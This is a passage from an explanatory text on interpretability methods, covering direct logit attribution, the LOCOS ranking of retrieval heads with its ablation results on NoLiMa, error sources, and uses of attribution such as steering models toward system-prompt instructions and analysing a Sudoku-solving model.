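*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its method with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), another recent method, and finds that most of MAttr's lead in CPR on MIB comes from circuits whose faithfulness exceeds 1. On the paper's own tasks, MAttr also had the highest CPR for faithfulness and the worst CMD. The comparison comes from a competitor, but anyone with the faithfulness curves can check it by calculating how much of the area under them lies above 1.

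The scores also average over questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates circuits on the two groups separately. In its data, the Llama model answers 122 of the 586 ARC challenge test questions incorrectly, so a circuit could score well overall without explaining these errors.

### A direct score that finds retrieval heads

Gema, Alex and Minervini's ranking of heads, which they call LOCOS, is a case where a direct score passes a demanding removal test. The aim is to find the heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer depends on the fact's meaning. Leaving out the final normalisation, a head's contribution from source position $j$ is

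$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\; u_w\cdot(x_j W_V W_O).$$

If the fact takes up $n$ of the $T$ available positions, the head's score at that step is

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{fact}}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{T-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{fact}}\phi_j .$$

The second term is what a typical stretch of $n$ tokens elsewhere in the text contributes. In the paper's invented example, the 12 tokens of the fact contribute 4.7, and the other 2,988 contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5. A head that favours the answer regardless of which tokens it attends to gets a score near zero.

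Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model must answer a question using a fact hidden in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of text, and can't find the answer by matching words. Their ablation replaces each selected head's query with an average, so the query no longer varies with the content. Before ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. Ablating the top five heads lowered the score to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads from the best earlier ranking, which is based on attention, lowered it only to 0.292. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

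One objection is that the test is circular. The ranking selects heads that write towards the answer, so removing them lowers the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues respond with a bottom-k test, which ablates the 50 heads with the most negative scores. These heads also have large contributions, but ablating them did no more damage than ablating random heads.

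The bottom-k test only partly answers the objection. A head can have a negative score because it supports the answer from other parts of the text, or because it writes against the answer when it reads the fact, in which case removing it should help the model. A better comparison set would contain heads that write equally strongly towards the answer from elsewhere in the text. Tests on other tasks are more convincing. The same ablation left arithmetic and the recall of learned facts close to normal, but on Qwen3-8B it reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs.

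Across six models and two further benchmarks, removing the heads chosen by LOCOS did the most damage in only six of the twelve combinations. In Gemma-3-27B, a version that used only attention weights found more damaging heads on NoLiMa. Ablating its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

### Three sources of error

Gema and colleagues list three reasons why a direct score can differ from a head's true contribution:

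- **Final normalisation.** They treat it as a common scale that doesn't affect the order of heads within a step. This is true of the division, but the learned gain differs between entries of the stream, so leaving it out can change the order.
- **Later attention heads.** These can amplify what a head wrote, or cancel it.
- **Later MLP layers.** A head's output may support the answer only after an MLP layer has transformed it.

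They argue that a tuned lens can correct the first two errors, because these are linear, but not the third. For later heads, this holds only while attention stays fixed.

In Gemma-3-27B, the corrected scores raised two heads in layer 11 that the direct scores had ranked low. When many heads were ablated, the corrected ranking closed much of the gap in damage between the direct ranking and the attention-based one. However, ablating only its first few heads did less damage than ablating the first few heads of the direct ranking.

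The ranking's poor agreement with exact patching is consistent with its success on NoLiMa. Exact patching tested one head at a time, whereas the removal test took out up to 50 together. If heads can replace one another, their effect may appear only when several are removed together.

### Direct attribution or intervention?

LOCOS needs one forward pass per example to score every head. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching the heads one by one takes about a hundred times as much compute in their models. Direct attribution also avoids unnatural mixtures of activations and self-repair, because the pass is an ordinary run of the intact model. The scores add up to the logit when the final scale is held fixed, so one can group heads, or split a head's contribution between parts of the prompt, without counting anything twice. DLA is the right tool for finding out which components wrote a particular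 answer.

Interventions are useful because people usually want to know what the model depends on. Kadem and Zheng argue for them from the history of attention weights. Researchers long treated high attention as a sign of importance, until studies in 2019 found that very different attention patterns could give the same predictions, and that removing some heads with high attention weights made little difference. DLA is better evidence than an attention weight because it measures a term that the model adds to the logit, but it doesn't measure what the model would do without the head.

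Interventions have a similar gap. Kadem and Zheng point out that the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present, which is often false because backup components take over or later components compensate.

### How researchers use DLA in 2026

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use DLA to choose which heads to edit when a user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and should take priority. For example, the operator may ask for an answer in English and the user for one in French. For each head, they add up the direct contributions of each instruction's tokens to the logit of the first word the model would write. Where the user's instruction contributes more, they scale the head's values up at the system prompt's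 tokens and down at the user's.

In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, editing heads chosen for their direct effects raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 4.9% to 92.0%. This is a causal test of the whole procedure, but it doesn't separate the choice of heads from the strength of the edit. Separating them would require making the same edits in randomly selected heads. The edit also changes what later components receive, so part of the improvement may come from indirect effects.

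*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* uses DLA to explain what heads do in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Mean ablation supported the role that DLA suggested for one head. The paper also tests whether the model uses information that such heads could use. In 300 board positions, the researchers changed the directions in the residual stream that encode which digits a row, column and box already contain, so that the model's next digit seemed to be taken. Doing this at layer 4 lowered the digit's logit by about 25 and changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information, but it doesn't identify which heads carry it to the output.
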